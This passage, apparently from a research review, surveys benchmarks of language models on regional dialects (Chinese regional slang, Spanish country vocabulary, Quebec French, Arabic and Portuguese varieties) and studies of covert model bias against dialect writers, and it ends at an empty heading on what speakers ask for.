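There is still little data for comparing how models perform on standard Hindi and its dialects. *INDIC DIALECT* (2026), a new benchmark for Indian dialects, points out that existing Hindi test sets cover only standard Hindi and contain no parallel dialect examples.

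The *Global PIQA* results for South Slavic dialects are useful because they include 2026 models. The gap for Cerkno Slovenian comes from about seven questions answered correctly in standard Slovenian but not in the dialect, with none the other way around. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all seven would go the same way about once in 64 tries. The gap for Torlak Serbian is at most two questions and could easily be chance.

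Except for *Global PIQA*, the tests that allow a comparison used models well behind the current ones. The strongest models in the Vietnamese, Basque and Spanish tests date from 2024, and the Bengali test left out commercial models.

| Language | Varieties compared with the standard | Who wrote the dialect text | Strongest model tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 6 | speakers from each region | GPT-4o | 1.0 points on average, 2.0 at most |
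| Bengali | 9 | mostly Gemma 3 27B, corrected by speakers | Gemma 3 27B | no gap in points; 8.7 out of 10 relative to its standard answers, 7.8 in Chittagong |
| Basque, inference | 3 | 12 speakers | Gemma 2 27B | 7.9 points |
| Basque, stories | 1 | Latxa 70B, checked by a linguist | Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 points (Latxa 70B: 1.1) |
| Spanish | 5 | 6 speakers | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.2 points |
| Slovenian, Croatian and Serbian | 4 | Gemini models, corrected by speakers | the best model for each variety | 0 to 8 points |

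## Chinese and Spanish: whether models know regional words

Most of the tests so far put one question into several varieties, so a model could lose points because of a dialect word or because any rewording hurts its performance. A regional-knowledge test measures whether the model knows the regional word itself. For example, some Chinese speakers in Singapore and Malaysia order Milo, a chocolate malt drink, as *tī qiú*, literally "kick a ball". A model that takes this for a remark about football doesn't know the regional meaning, however the rest of the question is worded.

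The drawback of giving each region its own questions is that one set may be harder than another. If a model scores 80% on one set and 60% on another, the 20-point difference may be due more to the questions than to the model. *RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by giving the test to people as well.

### Questions from five Chinese-speaking regions

RegioZH has 2,607 multiple-choice questions on the Chinese used in mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia. Three native speakers from each region wrote that region's questions from scratch and checked every expression against dictionaries, news articles or encyclopedias. Three specialists in Chinese linguistics then reviewed 2,750 candidate questions and discarded those they couldn't fix.

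A typical question gives a remark and four possible replies, and asks which replies show that the listener understood, or misunderstood, the remark. In one Taiwanese question, a friend says that Old Zhang is obsessed with "dry swimming", which is slang for mahjong. Replying that Zhang has been lucky lately and played until the small hours shows that the listener understood, but asking whether he works as a lifeguard does not. More than one reply can be right, and a model gets credit only if it picks all the right ones and no others. There are 15 possible combinations, so random guessing would score about 7%. Always giving the most common answer for the region would score 20.5%.

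Zheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1. Most of the others were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the number of points below the human score in brackets.

| Region | People | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 85.6 | 81.0 (4.6) | 78.8 (6.8) | 58.1 (27.5) |
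| Taiwan | 83.4 | 77.6 (5.8) | 81.9 (1.5) | 60.9 (22.5) |
| Malaysia | 78.1 | 71.9 (6.2) | 73.6 (4.5) | 54.2 (23.9) |
| Hong Kong | 81.5 | 61.5 (20.0) | 80.8 (0.7) | 39.4 (42.1) |
| Singapore | 79.5 | 57.7 (21.8) | 42.7 (36.8) | 31.5 (48.0) |

The average model scored 29.4 points higher on the Taiwanese questions than on the Singaporean ones. People scored only 3.9 points higher, so harder questions explain little of the difference.

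### Comparing regions through the human baseline

GPT-5.1 scored 9.1 points lower on the Malaysian questions than on the Mainland ones, but people also scored 7.5 points lower, so the drop is not clear evidence of a weakness in Malaysian Chinese. GPT-5.1 trails people by 6.2 points on the Malaysian questions and 4.6 on the Mainland ones, which is almost the same. On the Singaporean questions it trails people by 21.8 points, which is too much to be explained by margins of error of a few points.

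The 11 models score higher on average on Mainland questions than on Malaysian ones, but relative to the human baseline, they do slightly better on the Malaysian ones.

Of the two strongest models, DeepSeek-V3.1 practically matched people on the Hong Kong questions, while GPT-5.1 fell 20 points short. DeepSeek's score shows that a model can learn what these questions require. Most of them are in written Cantonese, which has its own grammar and vocabulary, and some models may have been unable to read the sentences at all. SEA-LION 27B, a model built for Southeast Asia, scored 8.5% on them, barely better than guessing. It scored 74.2% on the Taiwanese questions but only 36.9% on the Singaporean ones, even though Singapore is in Southeast Asia. Traditional characters, which both Taiwan and Hong Kong use, don't seem to be what makes the Taiwanese questions hard, since accuracy rose by only about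 half a point when Zheng and colleagues converted those questions to simplified characters.

No model scored close to people on the Singapore questions, but whether Singapore or Hong Kong comes last depends on the scoring. Questions with two or three right replies are harder to get exactly right, and some regions have a larger share of them than others. Zheng and colleagues recalculated the averages as if every region had the same mix. Singapore rose from 31.6% to 39.7%, and Hong Kong fell from 45.3% to 35.2% on the questions this calculation covers. Taiwan, the Mainland and Malaysia stayed well ahead, between 56% and 59%.

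The human scores also have weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues describe the people who wrote the questions but not the people who took the test. The scores are similar in all five regions, which suggests that people answered questions about their own region, since a Taiwanese reader would probably do badly on Singaporean slang. The published margins of error, about 3.5 points either way, are what one answer per question would produce. They don't account for differences between speakers, and a baseline from university students could differ by several points from one that includes older speakers.

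### Recognising a regional word without understanding it

A model might have learned a regional word but not use that knowledge unless prompted to. Zheng and colleagues therefore told five of the models to answer as an expert in the relevant region's Chinese. This persona prompt raised accuracy in 20 of the 25 combinations of model and region. The average gain was 3.8 to 3.9 points in Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore, 2.8 in Taiwan and 1.1 on the Mainland.

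These gains are small compared with the gap between models and people. On the Singaporean questions, the five models averaged 36.7% without the persona, about 43 points below people, and the persona closed roughly a tenth of that gap. Some of the gain may also come from naming the region, which the plain prompt did not do. For GPT-5.1, the strongest commercial model, the gain depended on the persona's wording. Its average across the regions was 69.9% with the plain prompt, 71.9% with the persona and 69.0% with a reworded persona.

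Asking the models to name the region and explain its local terms before answering had less consistent effects. It raised GPT-5.1's average to 75.4% and helped it in every region, but overall it improved only 14 of the 25 combinations. If a model explains a term wrongly, it will then reason from the wrong meaning.

This happened when Qwen3 30B answered a question about *kopi po*. It correctly identified *kopi* as the Southeast Asian word for coffee, but described *kopi po*, which is a weak coffee, as a strong black one. It then rejected the reply that recommended a milder taste for a first-time drinker and chose one about iced coffee.

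Zheng and colleagues looked for the same pattern inside three open models. A language model's *attention weights* set how much each word in a text contributes to the processing of the others. In the last layer of GLM-4 32B, regional words received more attention in the Singaporean questions than in the Taiwanese ones (0.0051 against 0.0038), but the model gave the right answer a lower average probability in the Singaporean questions (0.075 against 0.341). Qwen3 30B and SeaLLMs 7B showed the same mismatch. A word can receive high attention and influence the computation without the model understanding it, so this is weak evidence on its own.

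Asking the models to explain the regional words gives stronger evidence. When GLM-4 got a Singaporean question wrong, it explained the words correctly 40% of the time, compared with 69% when it got the question right. When it got a Mainland question wrong, it explained the words correctly about half the time. Mainland questions contain 2.9 regional expressions on average, compared with about 1.6 in the Singaporean and Taiwanese ones, and a model may know each expression but still fail to put them together. Three language models judged the explanations by majority vote, and they agreed with human judges 87% of the time in a sample of 100.

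The models were also confident when they were wrong. In a separate procedure, Zheng and colleagues made Qwen3 30B assign a probability to every possible set of replies. On the Singaporean questions, it gave its chosen set a probability of 0.79 on average, but that set was correct 6.4% of the time.

Vocabulary caused 52% to 67% of the three models' errors, and not knowing local customs or institutions caused another 18% to 31%, according to the language models that classified the errors. In one Hong Kong question, somebody complains about waiting two hours for a doctor's appointment. One reply suggests the emergency department because it would be quicker. The reply contains no difficult words, but it makes no sense to anyone who knows how long people wait there. RegioZH therefore measures knowledge of local customs and institutions as well as vocabulary.

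### Words for "car" in 21 Spanish-speaking countries

Understanding a regional word is different from knowing where people use it. A model may understand that *coche*, *carro* and *auto* all mean "car" but not know which one to use in a letter to a customer in Bogotá. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (Kawasaki, 2026) tested whether models know which words people use in which countries.

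The answers come from VARILEX, a database in which local linguists recorded the usual words for 934 concepts in 20 countries and Puerto Rico. For "car" it lists six words: *auto*, *automóvil*, *carro*, *coche*, *concho* and *máquina*. Only *coche* is usual in Spain. In Argentina, *auto*, *automóvil* and *coche* are all usual, while people in many other Latin American countries prefer *carro*.

Kawasaki told each model that it came from a particular country and asked about its vocabulary in two formats. In the yes–no format, for example, the model had to answer whether it usually calls a car *carro*. The right answer for a Spaniard is no. In the multiple-choice format, the model had to select the words it would use from all six words.

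The multiple-choice score is the number of words in both the model's selection and the correct answer, divided by the number in either. If a model playing a Spaniard chooses *coche* and *auto*, one word out of two matches, so it scores 0.5, or 0.43 after a correction for lucky guesses. If a model playing an Argentine chooses only *coche*, one word out of three matches, so it scores 0.33, or 0.22 after the correction. A model that knows only the vocabulary of Spain therefore gets some credit in any country that shares words with Spain.

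Kawasaki tested ten models, none of them among the strongest of 2026. GPT-4o did best in the multiple-choice format, scoring 0.346 on a scale where 1 is perfect and a simple guessing rule scored 0.137. It also had the highest accuracy in the yes–no format, at 70.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Nine models scored highest on Spain in the multiple-choice format, and eight did in the yes–no format.

### Country rankings in two question formats

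Below Spain, the order of the countries depends heavily on the format. The table gives six countries' ranks out of 21, calculated from Kawasaki's scores, for the ten-model average and for GPT-4o alone.

| Country | Ten models, yes–no | Ten models, multiple choice | GPT-4o, yes–no | GPT-4o, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Argentina | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Mexico | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
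| Colombia | 2 | 17 | 2 | 19 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 21 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Chile | 20 | 21 | 21 | 21 |

Equatorial Guinea, the only Spanish-speaking country in sub-Saharan Africa, ranks last when models judge a single word and third when they choose from a list. Kawasaki suggests that the models have seen very little text from the country, which makes single words hard to judge, but that its vocabulary is close to Spain's, which helps them choose from a list. The country also ranks last on single words because five of the ten models almost never answered yes for it or did so far less often than for other countries. Three of those five scored zero. Equatorial Guinea ranked seventh for GPT-4o, which did not show this pattern.

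The yes–no scores are sensitive to such habits because of how they combine two shares. *Precision* is the share of the model's yes answers that are right, and *recall* is the share of the words in real use that it accepts. The score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted only 1.5% of the words that people use, so its F1 was 0.029 overall and zero in 15 countries. This may be because the yes–no questions asked what it "usually" calls something, such as a car. It scored 0.259 in the multiple-choice format, well above the guessing rule, so its yes–no answers greatly understate its knowledge of these words.

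Saying yes too often, by contrast, can raise a model's F1. Yes is the right answer to half of the yes–no questions, so a program that always said yes would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite (0.696) and GPT-4o (0.687) beat that. Ministral 3 8B came close, with 0.658, because it accepted 91% of the words in use, though its accuracy was only 52.7%, barely above chance.

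Kawasaki used rank correlations to test whether each model's scores put the countries in a similar order in the yes–no and multiple-choice formats. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.83 for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, 0.59 for GPT-4o and below 0.20 for six of the ten models. For most of these models, then, the order of countries in one format is almost no help in predicting the order in the other. On average, models scored higher on Colombian than on Argentine Spanish in the yes–no format but not in the multiple-choice format. Spain's first place is much more reliable, since it holds in both formats for GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite.

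### Chile's low scores

All ten models got their lowest multiple-choice scores on Chile, between 0.125 and 0.152, which is about what the guessing rule earned overall. Chile ranks fourth among the 21 countries in amount of web text, so Kawasaki points to its vocabulary, which is very different from Spain's, as the likely reason.

But distance from Spain's vocabulary can't be the whole explanation. By Kawasaki's measure, the vocabularies of Colombia and Costa Rica are even further from Spain's than Chile's is, yet GPT-4o scored 0.299 and 0.331 on them, about twice its score on Chile. The ten models' scores on Chile are also suspiciously alike. GPT-4o scored twice as high as Qwen2.5 7B on Spain (0.498 against 0.246), but only 0.152 against 0.125 on Chile. If the questions were merely difficult, the better models should still have had a clear advantage.

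An error in the answer key would produce this pattern, because knowing Chilean Spanish would not help. Kawasaki mentions that flaws in the database's labels may contribute to the differences between countries, but does not single out Chile. The yes–no results are also consistent with an error, since GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scored 0.406 and 0.465 on Chile, below the 0.5 expected from random answers. The study has no human baseline, so it remains unclear whether the key is wrong. Testing a few dozen Chileans on the same questions would probably settle this, since they would also score badly if it were.

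An earlier study gives another reason for doubt. *Es igual pero no es lo mismo* (Mayor-Rocher, Pozo and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on seven varieties of Spanish, with 20 questions on grammar and 10 on vocabulary. The questions were the same for every variety, but the right answers differed. For instance, the right word for the seed of the common bean on the Caribbean coast of South America is *caraotas*, not *frijoles* or *alubias*. GPT-4o got 29 of the 30 answers right for Spain, 28 for the region around the River Plate, which includes Buenos Aires, 24 for Chile, and 21 or 22 for each of the other four varieties. For Chile, it got nine of the ten vocabulary questions right.

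With so few questions, a score of 24 isn't reliably better than 21. But a model that chose nine out of ten Chilean words correctly in 2025 is unlikely to show almost no knowledge of Chilean vocabulary in a larger test.

Scores on the 2025 test also depend on which usage counts as correct. *Agua* ("water") is a feminine noun, and textbooks prescribe *esta agua* for "this water", but many people in Spain say *este agua*. Mayor-Rocher and colleagues counted the everyday form as correct for Spain, so the eight of nine models that chose the textbook form were marked wrong.

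### Web text and distance from Spain

Both Spanish studies examined whether the amount of web text from each country could explain their results, using a collection that sorts Spanish web pages by origin. Spain accounts for more than half of this text, with 48.8 billion tokens. Mexico has 10.8 billion, although its population is more than twice Spain's, and Equatorial Guinea has 20 million.

Mayor-Rocher and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between the amount of text from a region and the models' average score there. Kawasaki's analysis included both the amount of text and each country's *lexical distance* from Spain, which is 0 when two countries have exactly the same usual words and 1 when they share none. The amount of text generally had the stronger association with a country's score in the yes–no format, while lexical distance did in the multiple-choice format.

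Colombia fits both patterns. It has the fifth-largest amount of text and the vocabulary furthest from Spain's, and it ranks high in the yes–no format and low in the multiple-choice one. Cuba does not fit, because it ranks nineteenth in both formats on average even though its vocabulary is the closest to Spain's.

These associations rest on very few cases, seven regions in one study and 21 countries in the other, and Spain is an extreme case in both. Its distance from itself is zero by definition, while every other country is at least 0.54 away, so its high scores strongly influence the result. Nobody outside the companies knows how much text from each country the models were trained on, and the amount of web text is only a stand-in. The data also can't show that adding Colombian text to a model's training would improve its Colombian Spanish.

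### Quebec and France

French allows a similar comparison between two regions with their own norms. For Portuguese, *P3B3* (2026) tests which national variety models write in, rather than which regional words they know.

*Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* tested 111 models on the meanings of 4,633 expressions from Quebec and 4,938 from France. One Quebec expression, *attache ta tuque avec de la broche* (literally "fasten your woolly hat with wire"), means "brace yourself". The models had to choose the right definition from ten, and GPT-4o mini wrote most of the wrong ones. Seventy-three models did significantly better on the expressions from France, 10 did better on those from Quebec, and 28 showed no clear difference. Nearly all of the 10 were weak models that scored below 20% on the Quebec expressions.

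Models in the middle of the range had the largest gaps. Aya Expanse 32B scored 81.5% on the expressions from France and 53.9% on those from Quebec, while Kimi K2, a much larger Chinese model, scored 82.8% on both. None of the eight models specialised in French was among the best, probably because most of them were trained on texts written in France or translated from English. Models trained to reason at length had no advantage either, since longer reasoning can't supply the meaning of an expression that was missing from the training data.

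The Quebec expressions may be less familiar to Quebecers than the expressions from France are to people in France. The main source for France is a book of the French public's 1,001 favourite expressions, while the main source for Quebec is a general dictionary of Quebec expressions, which probably includes many that few Quebecers use today. The researchers plan to measure a human baseline, which would show how much of the gap comes from this difference in familiarity. Until then, the 27.7-point gap of Aya Expanse 32B is best treated as an upper estimate. The smaller gaps in the strongest models are also hard to interpret, because the expressions come from public sources and the models may have seen the definitions during training.

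Chaoui and Khoury (2026), in *QFrBLiMa*, tested whether models know which words belong to Quebec. They took 241 pairs of terms from Quebec's official terminology database, such as *casse-tête* (Quebec) and *puzzle* (France) for a jigsaw puzzle, and wrote five pairs of sentences for each. A model had to pick the Quebec sentence in each pair. It saw each pair in both orders, and the pair counted as correct only if the model was right both times.

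Gemini 3.8 Flash was right on 93.5% of the pairs, Claude Opus 4.8 on 76.2% and GPT-5.4 on 66.6%. Mistral NeMo, Qwen3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B were right in both orders on only 7% to 12%, because they chose the first sentence more than 80% of the time. If the test had used only one order, they would have scored about 50%.

These scores don't measure a gap, because the test doesn't compare how well the models serve Quebecers and French people. It also has no human baseline, and many Quebecers would probably get some of its pairs wrong. One pair requires knowing that *pomme de terre*, the ordinary French word for "potato", is also a Quebec name for a wild berry.

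## How models judge dialect writers, whether they reply in dialect, and what speakers want

The tests described so far measure accuracy. A model could answer every question in Bavarian correctly and still judge the writer to be uneducated, or reply in formal German that the writer finds stiff. Accuracy scores miss both problems, so researchers test for them with other experiments. They also survey speakers about what they want from the technology.

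### From accents to word probabilities

Studies of how models judge dialect writers borrow the *matched-guise test*, a method from 1960. Listeners hear the same passage in two accents and answer questions about the speakers, as *Aligning to What?* (2025) describes. One person usually records both versions, so a difference in the ratings must come from the accent.

Hofmann, Kalluri, Jurafsky and King (2024) adapted the method to language models. They put a tweet in AAVE, or a standard English version with the same meaning, into a sentence such as "A person who says … is". They then compared the probabilities of the adjectives that could come next. For an adjective x and n pairs of tweets, the association with AAVE is

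q(x) = (1/n) Σ log [ p(x | AAVE tweet) / p(x | standard tweet) ]

If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the AAVE tweet and 1% after the standard one, that pair contributes log 2 ≈ 0.69 to the average. A positive average means that the model associates the adjective more with AAVE than with standard English. Researchers call this association covert bias because the prompt mentions neither race nor dialect.

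Hofmann and colleagues found that models linked AAVE writers with adjectives such as "dirty" and "lazy", according to *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026). Larger models and models trained on human feedback had the same problem.

### Seven German dialects

Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, tested whether models judge German writers in the same way. They took 50 Wikipedia articles in each of seven varieties: Bavarian, Alemannic, Rhine Franconian, Ripuarian (spoken around Cologne), Low German, North Frisian and Saterland Frisian. GPT-4o translated the articles into standard German, and a native German speaker corrected the translations. The paper calls all seven varieties dialects, although Germany recognises Low German and Frisian as languages.

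Each prompt introduced two writers, A and B. One version included a dialect passage from one writer and its standard German equivalent from the other. A second version replaced the passages with a label such as "Writes in Alemannic German dialect". The ten models were GPT-5 Mini and nine open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, one of them built for German.

Bui and colleagues chose six traits that earlier research on German attitudes had linked to dialect speakers: careless, closed-minded, friendly, rural, temperamental and uneducated. In the association task, the model received ten adjectives, five for a trait and five for its opposite, and assigned each to A or B. The score adds two shares and subtracts 1:

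bias = (share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype) + (share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit its opposite) − 1

If the dialect writer gets four words like "illiterate" and one like "scholarly", and the standard writer gets the opposite, the score is 4/5 + 4/5 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 0 means no pattern, and −1 means the stereotype is fully reversed.

In the decision task, the model wrote a short profile of each writer and then made a recommendation. For example, it chose which writer to send to a careers stall hiring psychiatrists and which to a stall hiring farmworkers, or which should live among skyscrapers and which near open fields. The score is the average, with 1 for each stereotypical choice and −1 for each opposite choice.

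All ten models showed bias in both tasks. Of the 120 results per task (ten models, six traits and two versions of the prompt), 113 differed significantly from zero in the association task and 117 in the decision task. When given only the passages, GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on education in the decision task, meaning it gave the dialect writer the less educated option about 95 times in 100.

Friendliness is the only trait on the list for which the human stereotype favors dialect speakers. The models followed that stereotype when they made decisions, but in the association task, 9 of the 14 significant results linked the dialect writer with the unfriendly adjectives.

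Within a family of models, the larger one was usually more biased. When the models made decisions from the passages, this held in all 22 comparisons where the difference was significant. Larger models mostly do better on dialect accuracy tests, so by moving to a larger model a developer can improve accuracy for dialect speakers while making the model's judgements about them more biased.

### How far to trust the German scores

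Bui and colleagues tested whether the models were reacting only to odd-looking text. They distorted about half the words in the standard German passages, for instance by swapping letters or inserting unrelated words, and compared the result with the clean version. For every trait except friendliness, the models showed more bias against dialect than against the distorted standard German. Bias varied little across the seven varieties or across article topics.

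The noise check does not address differences in how the passages were written. Volunteers wrote the dialect encyclopedia articles, while the standard passages are corrected GPT-4o translations. These may read as more polished than a volunteer's article in any variety, so a model could associate the standard passage with education partly because of its style. The labelled prompts avoid this problem because they contain no passages.

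The scores also measure how consistently a model leans one way, not how strongly. Because the model has to choose between A and B, a slight leaning that always goes the same way earns the same score as a strong one. A score of 1.0 for "uneducated" therefore doesn't mean that the model would rate a dialect writer as very uneducated when judging that writer alone.

Kondapally and colleagues measured how much showing texts side by side affects models' ratings in English. They used 2,019 pairs of tweets in AAVE and standard English and had three models, including DeepSeek-V3, rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The AAVE tweets got worse ratings even when the models saw one tweet at a time, and the difference grew when they saw both together. Since the German study always presented two writers, its scores are probably higher than a test of single writers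 would give. Presenting writers side by side is still realistic for some uses, such as ranking job applicants.

Labelling the writer as a dialect speaker usually made the German bias stronger than showing the dialect itself did. In the decision task, 52 of the 60 comparisons showed a significant difference, and the label had the stronger effect in 88% of those. In the association task, 44 comparisons showed a significant difference, and the label had the stronger effect in 70% of those.

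Hofmann and colleagues found little bias when the prompt mentioned African Americans openly, but they named a racial group, whereas Bui and colleagues named a way of writing. Kondapally and colleagues also named the dialect, AAVE, and they too found that this increased the bias. Bui and colleagues note that developers' safety work has concentrated on racism and sexism and largely overlooked dialect. This would explain the pattern, since models may have learned to avoid negative statements about a race but not about a dialect.

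Training can at least partly reduce the bias. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give each AAVE tweet the same score it had given the standard version. This narrowed the difference for intelligence, politeness and several other traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but the improvement was inconsistent when it compared tweets with each other.

### Dutch, Egyptian Arabic and Nigerian English

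The closest replication in a third language concerns *Straattaal* ("street language"), an urban youth variety of Dutch with many words from Surinamese, Moroccan and Antillean languages, such as *doekoe* for "money". It marks a social group rather than a region. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 75 Straattaal words and their standard equivalents, and asked them to assign each word to one of two names, such as Mohamed and Martijn. A score of 1 means that a model assigned all the Straattaal words to the name that suggests a migrant background and all the standard words to the other.

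The models also rated the two varieties on scales from 0 to 100. The table's last two columns give the difference between the ratings in points, and a positive figure means that Straattaal was rated as lower class or more negative. Dutch people did the same tasks, but their word test used only six Straattaal words.

| | Word test | Lower social class | More negative overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch participants | 0.84 | 36 | 44 |
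| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.87 | 46 | 6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 | 45 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 52 | 11 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.55 | 52 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.48 | 40 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.41 | 43 | 29 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.05 | −10 | −10 |

Most of the models linked Straattaal with migrants and with a low social class, as the participants did. The two strongest commercial models sorted the words about as stereotypically as the participants. Naming the variety and the ethnic groups in the prompt raised the models' scores by 0.36 on average, in line with the German result, but did not change the participants' scores.

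Overall, the models rated Straattaal much less harshly than people did, partly because of the prompts. In a third of the prompts, Oldenhof and colleagues told the model to answer as someone who uses Straattaal, and every model then rated it above standard Dutch. Without any such instruction, the seven models would rate Straattaal about 25 points below standard Dutch on average, instead of 10. That gap is still much smaller than the participants' 44 points.

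In 100 of the 160 word tests that people completed, they sorted every word along the stereotype. Oldenhof and colleagues suspect that participants worked out what the two lists were and applied one rule throughout. The German method's forced choice between two groups encourages this, which is another reason to read scores near 1 as a sign of consistency.

*Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (Eida, Dolan and colleagues, 2026) compares the probabilities that five models assign to sentences in Sa'idi, the Arabic of southern Egypt, and to versions with Sa'idi features replaced by their Cairo equivalents. Many Egyptians regard Sa'idi as rural and uneducated. Four of the models gave the Cairo version the highest probability about 80% of the time, and the fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, did so about half the time. A model can assign a sentence a low probability without linking its author to bad traits,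 so this doesn't repeat the German finding. But it does mean that a test in "Egyptian Arabic", which usually means the Arabic of educated Cairo, can miss a gap inside Egypt.

Comparing AAVE with standard American English does not show whether models react to race or to prestige. Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, which come from the same country but differ in status. According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), they gave ten open models 260 sets of equivalent sentences and asked them to judge the writers as tenants, neighbours and roommates. The models associated different varieties with different stereotypes. Abdullah grew up in Bangladesh speaking the Chittagong dialect, in which models answered worst in the Bengali test. He recalls people guessing at his education as soon as he spoke.

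### What models write back

A chatbot that understands a dialect can reply in the standard variety, in the user's dialect or in a bad imitation of it. Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reply to ten varieties of English. Native speakers wrote informal prompts, and native speakers evaluated the replies. According to Eida and colleagues, replies to varieties other than standard American and British English were often demeaning or stereotyped. They also report that when a model used features of the dialect, it often exaggerated them in a way that speakers took as mockery.

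Writing more dialect isn't always an improvement. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) asked linguists from nine English-speaking countries which of the grammatical features listed in eWAVE a chatbot should use. They rejected up to 90% of the features, depending on the country. For instance, all of them said that people often use *like* as a filler, as in "I am, like, really tired", but that a model should not.

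Oh and colleagues then showed speakers from six countries two versions of the same reply. One used informal grammar that users might write, and the other used only the features that the linguists had approved for a model. Speakers preferred the approved version in 81% of pairs and the informal one in 4%, with no preference in the rest. The preference was weakest among Indian speakers, who chose the approved version in 53% of pairs. Both versions used local words and spellings, such as the Irish *hot press* for a linen closet, so the result doesn't show that people would be just as happy with American English.

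Speakers also compared these texts with ones made by *Trans-EnV*, the method behind the broadest accuracy results for English, and found the *Trans-EnV* text less natural about 99% of the time. One of its Irish English sentences uses *thou*, which Irish annotators called archaic. This is another reason to treat the accuracy gaps that Lee and colleagues measured with *Trans-EnV* as rough estimates.

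Their benchmark, DialectLLM-Bench, tests 17 models on naming the variety used in a conversation and on picking the reply that suits the user's variety from several candidates. Even the strongest models, such as Claude Opus 4.1, got only about 70% right. No model reached 40% on Canadian English, and Qwen3 235B mistook 69% of the Canadian conversations for American English. Software generated the conversations from the linguists' rules. The models never had to write a reply, so the benchmark shows whether a model can recognise a suitable reply but not whether it would produce one.

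*DiaLLM* comes closer to testing whether models can write in dialect. It gave three small open models extra training on 20 million tokens of text from 18 varieties of English, then tuned them further, either in a general way or toward Australian, Indian or Northern British English. Human judges compared replies from Llama 3.1 8B without knowing which version had written them. Leaving out ties, they judged the version tuned to Indian English more dialectal than the ordinary one in 84% of comparisons, and the Northern British version in 87%. For Australian English the figure was 48%, no better than chance. There were only two judges per variety, and the two for Australian English hardly agreed with each other.

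The last stage of training visibly changed how the models wrote but barely affected their scores on standard and dialect benchmarks, so accuracy tests would not have revealed the change.

The researchers also tried rewarding the models for the number of dialect features in a reply. The training method that raised this number most produced the replies that judges found least dialectal. Some replies read oddly, such as a Northern British one about advice that fits "me core values". Inserting features from a list, however many, doesn't reproduce the way anyone speaks, and the speakers in Oh and colleagues' experiment would probably have rejected many of these replies.

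### Arabic and Portuguese replies

Arabic models have mostly had the opposite fault of falling back on the standard. *AL-QASIDA* tested nine models in 2024 on the dialects of eight countries. It scores a reply by multiplying two probabilities, each estimated by a separate program:

score = P(the reply is dialectal) × P(it comes from the right country)

A reply scores 0.4 if it has an 80% chance of being dialect rather than Modern Standard Arabic and a 50% chance of being Egyptian. When users wrote in dialect, almost all the models' scores were below 0.5. When the request was in English and named a dialect, GPT-4o was the only model to score above 0.13, and it did so in only half the dialects. One of the researchers needed 14 turns of conversation to get ChatGPT to answer in Egyptian.

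Most of the failures were replies in Modern Standard Arabic. Native speakers of Egyptian and Syrian Arabic found two chatbots' replies fluent and helpful but in the wrong variety. The researchers suspect that the later stages of training cause this, because people write and rate example answers in those stages, mostly in formal Arabic. A version of Command-R+ without those stages stayed in dialect more often, though partly because it repeated the user's words, and it was much worse at following instructions. Adding five sample exchanges in dialect to the prompt raised the finished Command-R+'s scores, which suggests that it already had some ability to reply in dialect.

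A 2026 competition followed up on this work with 45 systems from six teams. *AMIYA Shared Task* (Robinson, 2026) reports that some of the systems had learned to produce dialect words but became less fluent or coherent as a result. Al Kautsar and colleagues found that GPT-5 still replied in the requested country's dialect less than half the time.

Pluricentric languages have more than one national standard. *P3B3* tested which one models use in Portuguese, with 74 conversations on everyday topics such as transport and shopping, where Brazil and Portugal use different words. The user's messages did not mention either country. Gemini 3 Flash rated each reply from fully Brazilian (0 in the table) to fully European (100).

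| Model | No instruction | Told to use European Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| AMALIA 9B (built for European Portuguese) | 91.2 | 95.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.7 | 99.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 49.2 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 44.5 | 93.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 17.7 | 23.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.3 | 67.8 |

Most of the 20 models wrote Brazilian Portuguese by default, and the larger, newer ones scored closer to the middle of the scale. But a user in Lisbon wants a score near 100 and one in São Paulo wants a score near 0, so a model that scores 50 with both serves neither well. The second column is more useful, and it shows that the newest models can write European Portuguese when asked. Gemini 3 Flash rated its own replies, which may have inflated its scores, but on a sample of replies from 12 models, its ratings matched two linguists' about as well as the linguists matched each other.

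Weaker models often slipped back into Brazilian Portuguese after the first reply, using words such as *geladeira* for "fridge". A user might have to repeat the instruction several times in a conversation.

### What speakers ask for

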